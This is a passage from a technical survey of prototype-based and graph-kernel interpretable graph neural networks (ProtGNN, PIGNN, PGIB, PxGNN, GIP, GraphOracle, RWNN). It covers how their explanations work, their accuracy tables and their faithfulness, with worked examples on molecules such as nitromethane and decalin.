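The projected prototype represents a small subgraph, but ProtGNN compares it with the vector of a whole graph. This can go wrong, for example in the simple network that adds neighbours' vectors once and then sums over all nodes. That network gives nitromethane the vector (2, 4, 4) and a nitro group alone the vector (0, 3, 4). The squared distance between them is 5, so the similarity is only 0.18, even though nitromethane contains the whole group. Hydroxylamine, which has one nitrogen and one oxygen, has the vector (0, 2, 2) and therefore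 the same similarity to the nitro group.

A trained encoder can do better because the cluster term pulls the graphs of a class close to their prototypes. But a high similarity then reflects where training placed the two vectors, and the graph may not contain the subgraph shown to the user.

### Training after a projection

Zhang and colleagues projected the prototypes every 50 epochs once training had passed epoch 100. The first projection came at epoch 150, and a full 500-epoch run had eight. Between projections, training continues to change both the prototypes and the encoder. Each prototype drifts away from the vector it received, and the encoder produces a new vector for the subgraph that the old one came from.

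Even a small drift matters, because similarity falls steeply near an exact match. Right after a projection, the displayed subgraph has a similarity of 9.21 to its prototype. If training then moves their vectors apart by a squared distance of 0.1, the similarity drops to 2.40, and the subgraph is only a rough guide to the prototype the model uses.

A run that reaches epoch 500 ends with a projection, so its drawings match its prototypes. But Zhang and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy stops improving. A model from epoch 190 would have trained for 40 epochs after its last projection, and one from epoch 140 would have had no projection at all.

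ProtoPNet avoids this drift by freezing the encoder and prototypes after projection and then retraining only the final layer, as Elhadri and colleagues explain. The drawings therefore stay accurate, and the class weights can adapt to the prototypes' new positions.

Rymarczyk, Dobrowolski and Danel (2022), in *ProGReST*, do much the same for a graph model that predicts numerical properties of molecules. During training, a fast projection moves each prototype to the nearest vector of a single node. Such a vector mixes information from several atoms, so nobody can tell which atoms it represents. They therefore run the full tree search once at the end, then adjust only the final layer's weights. In one test, the fast projection took 10 seconds and the tree search took 1,760. *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) instead trains a generator to produce the prototype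 graphs.

### Highlighting the matching part of the input

ProtGNN explains a prediction with similarities and drawings of prototypes, but it doesn't mark any atoms in the molecule it has classified. ProtGNN+, an extended version, adds a sampler that selects the part of the input most similar to each prototype. For prototype *k* and the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, a small neural network computes a score between 0 and 1:

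$$e_{ij}=\sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i\,\|\,z_j\,\|\,p_k])\big)$$

Here *z* is a node's vector from the encoder and σ is the sigmoid. GSAT's extractor scores edges in a similar way, but this network also receives the prototype, so the same bond can score high for one prototype and low for another. With two classes and five prototypes each, a molecule gets ten sets of edge scores.

For each prototype, training adjusts the sampler to maximise

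$$\mathrm{sim}\big(p_k, f(G_s)\big)-0.01\cdot\max\Big(0,\ \sum e_{ij}-10\Big)$$

where *f* is the encoder and *G*ₛ is the input graph with its edges weighted by their scores. The second term discourages subgraphs with a total edge score above 10. But each extra point costs only 0.01, so the sampler benefits from exceeding the limit whenever this raises the similarity by more than that. The label doesn't appear in this objective. Unlike GSAT's extractor, the sampler therefore gets no direct reward for signalling the class through its choice of edges.

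ProtGNN+ computes its similarities from the selected subgraphs instead of the whole graph. For each prototype, its instance-level explanation shows a drawing of the prototype, the highlighted part of the input, their similarity and the prototype's weight. Readers need the similarity to interpret the highlight, because the sampler searches for the best match to every prototype, including those of the wrong class, and can highlight something even in a graph that contains nothing like the prototype.

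Tree search could find these subgraphs too, but far more slowly. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, training took about 11 minutes with the sampler and more than two hours with tree search. ProtGNN without highlighting took about 8 minutes, and an ordinary GNN took 3.

Switching from the whole graph to subgraphs could change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays the same if two conditions hold. The vectors must satisfy certain limits on distance, which for the correct class keep each subgraph's vector close to that of the whole graph. The correct class must also lead the runner-up, before softmax, by at least

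$$2m\ln\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where *m* is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that also sets the distance limits. With five prototypes per class, this lead is always more than 10 ln 2, or 6.9. Softmax turns a lead of that size into a probability over 1,000 times that of the runner-up, so the guarantee covers only predictions that were almost certain anyway. For less certain predictions, the measured accuracies are a better guide.

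### Accuracy and case studies

Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared ProtGNN and ProtGNN+ with the same GNNs without prototypes. They averaged accuracy over three random splits, with 10% of the data for testing. The encoders in the table are GIN and the graph convolutional network (GCN), another standard GNN. Graph-SST2 and Graph-Twitter contain sentences labelled by sentiment, and BA-Shape is a node classification task based on house shapes.

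| Dataset | GCN | ProtGNN with GCN | ProtGNN+ with GCN | GIN | ProtGNN with GIN | ProtGNN+ with GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| BBBP | 84.6% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| Graph-SST2 | 89.7% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| BA-Shape | 91.9% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

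ProtGNN was more accurate than the original network in 12 of 15 comparisons, which include a third encoder, GAT. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. A test split with a tenth of MUTAG has about 19 molecules, so a single molecule changes accuracy on that split by about 5 points. On Graph-Twitter, prototypes raised GIN's accuracy by 9 points but lowered GAT's from 69.6% to 64.8%. Overall, the prototypes caused little or no loss of accuracy in these tests.

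Later results depended heavily on the set-up. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reported 51% for ProtGNN on BA-2motifs, about the same as guessing, and 64% on BAMultiShapes. Proszewska and Siddharth got 100% and 85%. Christiansen and colleagues gave each node its number of triangles, a strong clue to a house motif, while Proszewska and Siddharth gave ProtGNN no node features, so missing features can't explain the poor results.

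The evidence on explanations in 2022 came from case studies. For a MUTAG molecule, Zhang and colleagues drew the prototypes with the largest weights next to the matching parts of the molecule. The mutagen prototypes contained nitro groups and carbon rings, both of which Zhang and colleagues regard as signs of mutagenicity. In one match, the sampler highlighted a nitro group and part of a ring. Luo and colleagues left carbon rings out of their ground truth, so by their standard the rings would be errors.

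Zhang and colleagues also compared ProtGNN+ with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on one molecule and one BA-Shape node. ProtGNN+ highlighted the nitro group in the molecule and the house motif around the node, which both post-hoc explainers missed, but two examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

### Similar vectors and visible likeness

A prototype explanation shows the user two drawings that are meant to look alike. The model measures similarity as a distance between vectors, which may not match what a person sees. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, raised this objection to ProtoPNet and tested it on photos of 200 bird species.

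The first experiment used photos that ProtoPNet classified correctly and in which its prototypes matched sensible places, such as a head prototype matching the bird's head. Noise too faint for people to notice was then added to move the match elsewhere. In one case, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had for the real head. ProtoPNet still classified all the altered photos correctly.

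In the second experiment, they altered the training photos of half the species with JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. They then tested photos of these species with and without compression. The two versions looked nearly identical to people, but the network's similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed one. The network had learned to rely on the compression traces, and its explanations did not reveal this.

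Later work on images suggests the same conclusion. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photos of cars, and the classifier still classified birds with 85% accuracy.

Proszewska and Siddharth write that prototype GNNs have interpretability problems similar to those of prototype networks for images, as do Christiansen and colleagues. But the evidence for graphs is less direct. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 concern images and one concerns graphs.

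The noise experiment is hard to apply to molecules, because any change to an atom or bond would be visible in the drawing. The compression experiment has a closer counterpart. If the mutagens in a dataset were mostly large molecules, an encoder that sums node vectors could place a molecule near a prototype because of its size. The user would see a nitro group in the prototype and assume it was the reason for the match. Elhadri and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in images, where users can't tell from a match whether it depends on colour, shape or texture.

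The mismatch is unavoidable for some pairs of graphs. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. If each node records only its element, the Weisfeiler–Lehman test can't distinguish the two molecules, so an encoder subject to the limit that Xu and colleagues proved can't either. A prototype projected onto decalin would therefore match bicyclopentyl with the maximum similarity of 9.21.

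Zhang and colleagues call their explanations "always faithful" because the model uses the similarities to compute its prediction. Christiansen and colleagues agree that such explanations are faithful to the prototypes, but argue that they aren't guaranteed to be faithful to a subgraph of the input, because prototypes and subgraphs don't correspond one to one. On MUTAG, ProtGNN's subgraphs did only somewhat better than random ones of the same size. Feeding the model only the ProtGNN subgraph changed whether its prediction was correct for 10% of molecules, compared with 18% for the random subgraphs.

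Hoffmann and colleagues do say that ProtoPNet's explanations usually make sense to people, and that training on altered images makes them more robust, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. For molecules, Rymarczyk and colleagues offer some direct evidence that the matched parts are visibly alike. They showed a chemist a small set of compounds with the prototype atoms highlighted, then other compounds that matched the same prototypes. The model had correctly matched the same functional groups, and had also matched chains of alternating single and double bonds with aromatic rings, which have a similar electronic structure. This was an informal check of a few examples, and it can't rule out that the matches also depended on something the drawings don't show.

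Elhadri and colleagues list several remedies from research on images. One is to show several examples of each prototype so that people can see what the examples share. Another is to change one property of the input at a time and check whether the prototype still matches. For a molecule, this could mean replacing one oxygen of a nitro group and recomputing the similarity. If the similarity barely changed, the match would not depend on the intact nitro group, even if the drawing suggested that it did.

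## Prototypes made of nodes, training examples or whole graphs

ProtGNN shows the user a small real subgraph, but it predicts by comparing the vector of the entire input graph with a prototype vector that may no longer match that subgraph. Later designs narrow these gaps by changing what a prototype represents, what the model compares it with, or how it is visualized.

### Single nodes and their surroundings

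PIGNN, which Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco introduced in 2022, stores prototypes that represent single nodes. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on PIGNN, a GNN computes a vector for every node, and the model compares each one with each prototype. For each prototype, the model keeps only the best-matching node's similarity score, and a final layer predicts the class from these scores.

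After three rounds of message passing, a node's vector depends on everything within three edges of it, so each prototype represents a node together with its neighbourhood. Projection only has to move each prototype to the nearest node vector from its class and draw that node's neighbourhood. MUTAG has about 3,400 atoms, so checking them all is quick, whereas ProtGNN has to search among combinations of atoms. PIGNN also projects in every epoch and then adjusts only the final layer, so each epoch ends with prototypes that match their drawings exactly.

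The neighbourhoods can be large, though. In nitrobenzene, a nitro group attached to a six-carbon ring, eight of the nine non-hydrogen atoms lie within three bonds of the nitrogen. A drawing of that neighbourhood includes almost the whole molecule and doesn't show whether the ring mattered.

PIGNN therefore also shades the nodes. In a new graph, it takes the neighbourhood that best matches the most active prototype and gives each node *i* in it a score:

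$$e_i = \sum_{j \in P_c} w_{jc}\, s_{ij}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between a node and a prototype, *w* is the prototype's weight for the predicted class *c*, and *P* is the set of prototypes for that class. A node with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to prototypes with weights of 1 and 0.5 gets a score of 1.0. But the prediction uses only the node most similar to each prototype, so a node can get a high score even if none of its similarities counted towards the prediction.

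The thesis compares networks with and without ten prototypes per class, averaged over 15 runs:

| Dataset | GCN | PIGNN with GCN | GIN | PIGNN with GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 87.2% | 59.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| BA-Shapes | 91.2% | 96.3% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| MUTAG | 77.0% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 85.5% |

GCN's poor result on BA-2motifs depended on the training loss, which includes terms that push prototypes apart. Removing two of these terms raised accuracy to 99.4%.

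Even with those terms, some prototypes were duplicates. On a dataset of trees with attached grids, all the prototypes for one class showed a 3×3 grid. The thesis suggests that developers can use drawings of the prototypes to spot when the data lacks variety or the model has too many prototypes.

To test the explanations, the thesis masks the subgraph marked as most important and measures how much the predicted probability falls. On the Cora citation network, the probability fell by 0.50 for PIGNN and 0.07 for ProtGNN. For whole graphs, PIGNN's drop was 0.35 on MUTAG and only 0.16 on BA-2motifs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The small drop on BA-2motifs is hard to interpret, because a network that detects only houses would still predict "ring" after the ring was masked.

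### Comparing a selected subgraph with prototypes

In *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, Seo, Kim and Park (2023) argue that ProtGNN's prototypes can miss the important parts of a graph because the model compares whole graphs. In their MUTAG example, ProtGNN's prototype contains rings but no nitro group. Their model, PGIB, selects a subgraph and then compares only that subgraph with the prototypes.

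PGIB selects nodes with noise and a bottleneck penalty, as VGIB does, and has a loss term that favours connected selections. The readout then produces one vector, which PGIB compares with its prototypes using ProtGNN's similarity formula. Like ProtGNN, PGIB projects the prototypes by tree search.

PGIB starts with seven prototypes per class and periodically merges those that respond to the training data in nearly the same way. If one prototype has similarities of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 to three training subgraphs, and another has 1.9, 0.6 and 1.0, the model can delete one and add its weights to the other's. Ji and colleagues describe pruning or merging duplicates as a usual step in training prototype models.

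The user sees the selected atoms, a drawing of each prototype, and the points each prototype adds to each class (its similarity times its weight). These points don't account for the whole prediction, because the final layer also receives the selected subgraph's vector. In principle, the model could give every prototype a weight of zero and classify from that vector alone. The selector also learns from the label, so it could encode the class in its choice of atoms, like the extractors that produce degenerate explanations.

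PGIB reached an accuracy of 85.0% on MUTAG, compared with 80.5% for both GIN and ProtGNN. On NCI1, a larger set of compounds tested for activity against lung cancer, it reached 77.7%, compared with 75.0% for GIN and 74.1% for ProtGNN. The choice of readout affected accuracy more than the choice of model. On a protein dataset, accuracy was 77.1% with a maximum readout and 60.9% with a sum readout.

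Seo and colleagues tested the explanations on four molecular property tasks. When they kept only the half of the atoms with the highest selection probabilities, accuracy fell by 38 to 54 percentage points. When they removed that half instead, it fell by 64 to 80 points. These were the best or joint-best results among the five methods compared. But the selected half was still far from sufficient for accurate prediction, although some of the drop may come from showing the model incomplete molecules.

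### Prototype graphs drawn by a generator

*Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2022; journal version 2024) proposes PxGNN, which generates its prototypes as graphs.

Dai and Wang first train an encoder to classify graphs and a generator to rebuild graphs from the encoder's node vectors. They then group each class's graph vectors into a few clusters. For each cluster, they use the node vectors of the real graph nearest the centre as the starting point for one prototype.

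Training then adjusts these vectors, with a penalty for moving far from their starting values. The generator turns each vector into node features and gives every pair of nodes an edge weight between 0 and 1. An edge from the starting graph is kept if its weight is above 0.2, while a new edge is added only if its weight is above 0.8. These thresholds keep the prototype sparse and fairly close to a real graph.

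The encoder computes vectors for the input and the generated prototypes, and the model classifies the input by a weighted vote among the nearest prototypes. If the three nearest have similarities of −0.5, −1 and −2, softmax gives them weights of 55%, 33% and 12%. If only the first and third belong to the mutagen class, the predicted probability of "mutagen" is 67%.

The encoder processes the generated graph itself, so the prototype can't drift from its drawing as it can in ProtGNN. The drawing may still simplify the generated graph. Edges with weights of 0.3 and 0.9 can appear as identical lines, and a node's features don't have to represent a single element, so an atom could be partly carbon and partly nitrogen. The model still compares whole-graph vectors, so the drawings don't show why two graphs match.

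PxGNN was about as accurate as GIN. On MUTAG, both scored 87.1%, while ProtGNN scored 84.6%. Dai and Wang also fed the prototypes to a separate GNN and measured its confidence in the intended class. Its confidence averaged 94.5% for PxGNN's MUTAG prototypes and 55.9% for ProtGNN's. This comparison may favour PxGNN, because its prototypes start from whole molecules like those in the GNN's training data, while ProtGNN's are fragments.

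A test with known prototypes used 20 altered copies of each of ten sentence graphs, five from each of two classes. PxGNN's prototypes were 2.23 away from the originals in another network's vector space, compared with 2.88 for prototypes based on PGExplainer, the closest competitor in this test.

### Patterns made of clusters

A small subgraph may be the wrong kind of explanation for a prediction about a protein. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs*, give the example of enzymes, which have fewer helices, more and longer loops, and tighter packing than other proteins. Recognising such a pattern can involve dozens or hundreds of amino acids. Their model, GIP, therefore simplifies the input graph before comparing it with prototypes.

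GIP uses a GNN and an MLP to divide each node's membership among a fixed number of clusters. The loss favours clusters with many internal edges and few edges between them, and a second term discourages putting every node in the same cluster. If *S* is the table of memberships, *Z* contains the node vectors and *A* records the edges, the coarser graph has

$$X' = S^\top Z, \qquad A' = S^\top A S$$

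In nitromethane, one cluster might contain the carbon and another the nitro group. If each atom's vector encodes its element, in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, the clusters' vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2). An edge of weight 1 joins the clusters, and the nitro cluster also has an internal weight of 4 because each of its two bonds counts once in each direction. GIP can repeat this step to make the graph coarser.

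In GIP, the prototypes are learned graphs of the same kind as the coarsened input. A random walk kernel compares each prototype with this input by counting the walks they share, and a final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities. Because the prototypes are already graphs, they don't need projection, which Wang and colleagues say can bias an explanation.

A GIP prototype is still harder to read than a drawing of a nitro group. Its edges show how clusters connect, but its node vectors come from mixtures of GNN vectors and have no direct chemical meaning. The membership table links clusters in the input to atoms, though an atom can belong 60% to one cluster and 40% to another. Wang and colleagues report competitive accuracy, and better explanations than earlier methods, on artificial and real data.

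*From GNNs to Trees* (2025) takes coarsening further by building a tree of increasingly coarse graphs. Learned perturbations keep the branches different, and the model selects the most informative paths to explain its predictions at several scales.

### Predictions from weighted training graphs

Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, do without learned prototypes and use the training graphs themselves. They train a GIN in the usual way and then replace its final layer. For each new graph, the model finds the 50 training graphs with the nearest vectors and looks for the combination of them that best reproduces the new graph:

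$$\min_{\theta \ge 0}\Big\|\phi(x)-\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big\|^2, \qquad w_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j}$$

Here φ transforms the graph vectors, and a kernel gives the similarity between the transformed vectors. The weights *w* add up to 1, and the probability of a class is the total weight of the training graphs in that class.

Most weights are zero because similar neighbours are redundant. Suppose two training graphs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the new graph. If their similarity to each other is 0.9, only the first gets any weight. If it is 0.3, the first gets 63% of the weight and the second gets 37%. If only the first graph is a mutagen, the predicted probability of "mutagen" is then 63%.

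This explanation fully accounts for the final step, since the weights shown are the ones that produce the prediction. But it doesn't mark any atoms, and the user has to work out what the listed graphs have in common with the new one. It also doesn't summarize a class, because the training graphs used differ from one input to another.

In the experiment on NCI1, such a comparison could easily mislead a chemist. Bolević and colleagues gave the model only each atom's number of neighbours as a feature, not its element. If two of the molecules had a nitro group, the shared elements would look like an obvious reason for the match, even though they weren't in the model's input.

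Accuracy rose from 77.9% with the ordinary final layer to 82.7% with weighted training graphs when Bolević and colleagues used the version of the network that performed best on validation data. With the version from the end of training, the new method generally did worse, and they conclude that it is sensitive to the quality of the vectors. They tested one dataset and measured classification performance, not the quality of the explanations.

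### Real examples and learned averages

| Design | What it stores | What it compares | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN | vectors of real nodes | each node of the input | a real neighbourhood and a shaded part of the input |
| PGIB | vectors of training subgraphs after projection | a selected part of the input | selected atoms and training subgraphs |
| PxGNN | node vectors for generated graphs | the whole input | generated graphs |
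| GIP | learned graphs of clusters | a coarsened version of the input | patterns of connected clusters |
| GraphNNK | vectors of the training graphs | the whole input | training graphs with percentages |

Prototypes taken from the training data are real examples, so a chemist can check a prototype molecule's label, look up its properties or test it in a laboratory. But real molecules also contain details unrelated to their class, and one example doesn't show which details matter.

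A learned prototype can leave out some of those details, but the result may be impossible. Suppose half the mutagens in a cluster have a nitro group at one position on a ring, and half have it at another. A learned average could have a bond of weight 0.5 at each position, which no molecule has. PxGNN's thresholds would keep the bond from the starting graph and delete the other, producing a more realistic drawing that represents only half the cluster. The thresholds don't prevent errors such as a carbon with five bonds, although Dai and Wang note that developers could add chemical constraints.

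Adjusting the prototypes helped PxGNN. When Dai and Wang froze them at their starting graphs, the real graphs nearest the cluster centres, both accuracy and the measured quality of the prototypes fell by a large margin. This doesn't show that people would find the adjusted graphs easier to understand.

### Explanations of a whole class

In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) object that ProtGNN and PGIB learn prototypes for whole classes but are evaluated only on their explanations of individual graphs. A prototype might match one mutagen well but have little to do with how the model classifies other mutagens. They also criticise how much computation tree search requires.

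Their own model, GraphOracle, uses real subgraphs. It collects them before training by taking random walks from nodes with many neighbours. A GIN computes vectors for the input graph *G* and each subgraph *S*, and the model converts the distance between them into a "dependency":

$$\psi(G,S)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_G-z_S\|^2}{2}\right)$$

One or more ordinary layers predict the class from the full list of dependencies. An extra loss term encourages the model to assign each subgraph clearly to one class. To explain a class, GraphOracle ranks the subgraphs by their weights in the last layer.

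A dependency doesn't measure whether the input contains the subgraph. In the toy network from the ProtGNN example, nitromethane and hydroxylamine were both at a squared distance of 5 from a lone nitro group, so both would have a dependency of 0.08, though only nitromethane contains the group.

The ranking may not measure the importance of individual subgraphs. Most of the experiments used two layers, and the first can mix all the dependencies before the second receives them. A weight in the last layer then applies to a mixture, so tests are needed to show whether the ranking is useful.

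#### Removing the top-ranked prototypes

Liu and colleagues rank the prototypes or subgraphs by how much their weights differ between classes. They measure how far the probability of the correct class falls when the top-ranked ones are removed from the model's calculation, and again when only those are kept. A faithful class-level explanation should give a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

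The table shows these drops in percentage points for the top quarter, averaged over five runs. BACE contains molecules tested as inhibitors of an enzyme, and HIN contains networks of contacts between hospital staff and patients. The table omits a sixth dataset because its published scores for GraphOracle are inconsistent.

| Dataset | ProtGNN, top removed | ProtGNN, only top kept | PGIB, top removed | PGIB, only top kept | GraphOracle, top removed | GraphOracle, only top kept |
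|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 21.5 | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| BACE | 3.6 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 25.7 | 0.1 |
| BA-2motifs | 2.8 | 13.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| HIN | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 31.6 | 16.8 | 2.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ProtGNN and PGIB don't provide faithful class-level explanations, but the two models seem to fail for different reasons. PGIB's predictions hardly changed without its top prototypes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the final layer receiving the selected subgraph's vector directly, which lets the model bypass its prototypes on most of the datasets.

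ProtGNN has no such bypass, so its predictions must depend on its prototypes. On Mutagenicity, removing the top-ranked quarter of prototypes and keeping only that quarter both left the predictions almost unchanged. This suggests that the prototypes are largely interchangeable and that the ranking doesn't identify a few especially important ones. It doesn't show that the model ignores its prototypes.

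The comparison also favours GraphOracle in some ways. Liu and colleagues designed the test and tuned their own model's settings, but mostly used the published settings for the other two. PGIB was only 54% accurate on BA-2motifs in their runs, so its explanations there describe a model that was almost guessing. GraphOracle was the most accurate model on MUTAG, at 91%, but on Mutagenicity it reached only 76%, against 80% for ProtGNN and 82% for GIN.

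The drawings gave similar results on MUTAG. GraphOracle's top subgraph for mutagens was a nitro group, whereas PGIB associated that group with non-mutagens. But this drawing shows only one of the 100 subgraphs GraphOracle used on MUTAG, whereas the top quarter that preserved its predictions in the test contained 25.

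## Graph filters compared by random walks

GraphOracle and most prototype models compare graphs as vectors, while graph kernel networks compare the input directly with their filters, which are small learned graphs. As Proszewska and Siddharth describe these networks, a kernel first scores the similarity between the filters and the input, a second step combines each filter's scores, and an ordinary neural network then predicts the class from the result.

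What a filter means therefore depends on the kernel. RWNN and KerGNN both use the random walk kernel, as GIP does.

### Counting shared walks

A walk is a sequence of nodes in which each node is a neighbour of the one before. It can revisit nodes and go back along the edge it just used. Its length is the number of steps. The random walk kernel measures how similar two graphs are by counting the walks they have in common.

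It counts them by building a third graph, the product graph. Each node of the product graph is a pair of nodes, one from each original graph. An edge joins two pairs if their first members are neighbours in the first graph and their second members are neighbours in the second. A walk through the product graph is therefore two simultaneous walks, one in each original graph.

Nitromethane has four atoms without its hydrogens and a nitro group has three, so their product graph has 12 nodes. If the kernel ignores the elements, the counts are:

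| Walk length | Walks in nitromethane | Walks in the nitro group | Shared walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 144 |

The classical kernel for labelled graphs keeps only pairs of atoms of the same element. This leaves five pairs: one matches nitrogen with nitrogen, and four match an oxygen in the molecule with an oxygen in the nitro group. The nitrogen pair has an edge to each of the four oxygen pairs, which gives 8 shared walks of length 1 and 20 of length 2.

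### RWNN

*Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, 2020) introduced RWNN, which compares the whole input graph with each of its filters, called "hidden graphs". For each filter, the model learns a feature vector for every node and a weight for every possible edge (15 weights if the filter has six nodes). ReLU sets negative edge weights to zero. RWNN computes a separate kernel response for each walk length up to a chosen maximum, and a fully connected network predicts the class from all the responses.

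Because the filters' node features are continuous, two nodes rarely match exactly. RWNN therefore measures the similarity of each pair of nodes by the dot product of their feature vectors. If the features record elements, the similarity is 1 for two atoms of the same element and 0 otherwise. RWNN then weights each shared walk by the product of the similarities of its first and last node pairs.

The pairs in the middle of a walk don't affect RWNN's score, so RWNN counts walks that match only at their ends. Lee, Zhao and Akoglu (2024) identify this as a flaw in *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel*. In the nitromethane example, nitrogen–carbon–nitrogen counts as a match for nitrogen–oxygen–nitrogen, which raises the response at length 2 from 20 to 22.

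### What a filter contributes

Let *A* be the table of edges in the input graph and *X* its node features, and let *B* and *Z* be the same for the filter. The entry of *B*ᵖ for nodes *i* and *k* is the number of walks of length *p* between them (or their total weight, if the edges have weights). RWNN's response at length *p* is

$$k_p = \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l} (z_i \cdot x_j)\,(z_k \cdot x_l)\,(B^p)_{ik}\,(A^p)_{jl}$$

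where *i* and *k* are filter nodes, and *j* and *l* are input nodes. Writing out the dot products and collecting everything about the filter on one side gives

$$k_p = \sum_{a,b}\big(Z^\top B^p Z\big)_{ab}\big(X^\top A^p X\big)_{ab} = \mathrm{trace}\big(Z^\top B^p Z\; X^\top A^p X\big)$$

where *a* and *b* are features. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and conclude that the filter's effective parameters are only the entries of *Z*ᵀ*B*ᵖ*Z*, a table with one row and one column per feature.

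If the features record elements, each entry counts the walks that start at one element and end at another. For the nitro-group filter and nitromethane at length 2:

| Start and end of walk | Nitromethane | Nitro-group filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen to nitrogen | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| oxygen to oxygen | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| carbon to carbon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| carbon to oxygen, either direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
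| Total | | | 22 |

The model can't use anything about the filter's shape that these totals leave out.

#### Filters without node features

If all nodes have the same feature, the number 1, each table shrinks to a single entry:

$$k_p = (\text{walks of length } p \text{ in the input}) \times (\text{walks of length } p \text{ in the filter})$$

The filter then supplies one number per walk length, whatever its shape. This is also true when each node's only feature is a number that can differ between nodes, such as its number of neighbours, because each table still has one entry.

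Two six-node graphs show how much this hides. The triangular prism consists of two triangles with an edge between each pair of matching corners. The complete bipartite graph *K*₃,₃ has two groups of three nodes, with an edge from every node in one group to every node in the other, so it contains no triangles. In both graphs, every node has three neighbours. A walk can start at any of six nodes and has three choices at each step:

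| Walk length | Prism | *K*₃,₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 162 | 162 |

The two filters respond identically to every input, although a user would see triangles in only one of them. A filter with all 15 possible edges, each weighted 0.6, has the same walk counts because the weights at each node add up to 3.

Longer walks don't help, since both graphs have 6 × 3ᵖ walks of length *p* for every *p*. *Geometric Random Walk Graph Neural Networks via Implicit Layers* (2023) extends RWNN to walks of unlimited length, but without node features it would also fail to distinguish these two graphs.

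Without features, more filters don't help RWNN either. Each filter multiplies the same walk counts of the input by its own constants, and the next layer can already rescale the responses, so eight filters give the classifier no more information than one. Proszewska and Siddharth later measured redundancy between filters directly and used the results to design another model, XGKN.

#### How labels help

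Labels reduce the ambiguity because the kernel then counts walks separately for each combination of elements. If one triangle of the prism is carbon and the other is nitrogen, the prism has six carbon-to-carbon walks of length 1, two for each of its three carbon–carbon edges. If *K*₃,₃ has three carbons and three nitrogens, it has either none or four such walks, depending on how the carbons are divided between the groups, so the two filters no longer act alike.

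Atom labels don't help distinguish shapes in a region where all the atoms are the same. Decalin and bicyclopentyl, the two all-carbon molecules that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test can't tell apart, have the same number of walks of every length. RWNN therefore gives them the same responses, and filters with these two shapes would also be interchangeable.

The filters' own features create another ambiguity, because training can set them to fractions of an element. Carbon tetrachloride has one carbon bonded to four chlorines and no ring. A filter with this shape gives the same responses as a ring of four nodes whose features alternate between 0.71 carbon and 1.41 chlorine (1/√2 and √2):

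| Walks | Carbon tetrachloride filter | Ring filter |
|---|---|---|
| length 0, carbon to carbon | 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| length 0, chlorine to chlorine | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| length 1, carbon to chlorine | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| length 2, carbon to carbon | 4 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |
| length 2, chlorine to chlorine | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |

The totals are also equal for all longer walks. A user who saw the second filter would conclude that the model had learned a ring, but that filter would respond to every molecule exactly as the first does. GKNN rules out fractional atoms like these by allowing only discrete node features and edges.

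### The planted-motif test

Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis tested whether RWNN's filters reveal the pattern that separates two classes. They built five datasets of 1,000 graphs, one for each motif: a ring, a star, a grid, a ladder and a "caveman" graph made of four linked triangles. Each graph started as a random graph with 100 to 200 nodes. They attached the motif to make a positive example, or a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges to make a negative one.

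The model used eight filters with six nodes each, walks up to length 3 and no node attributes. After training, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis drew two filters for each dataset and found that the filters shared some properties with the motifs. Both caveman filters contained two triangles, the ring filters contained long cycles, and the grid and ladder filters contained cycles of four nodes. In the star filters, some nodes had more connections than others.

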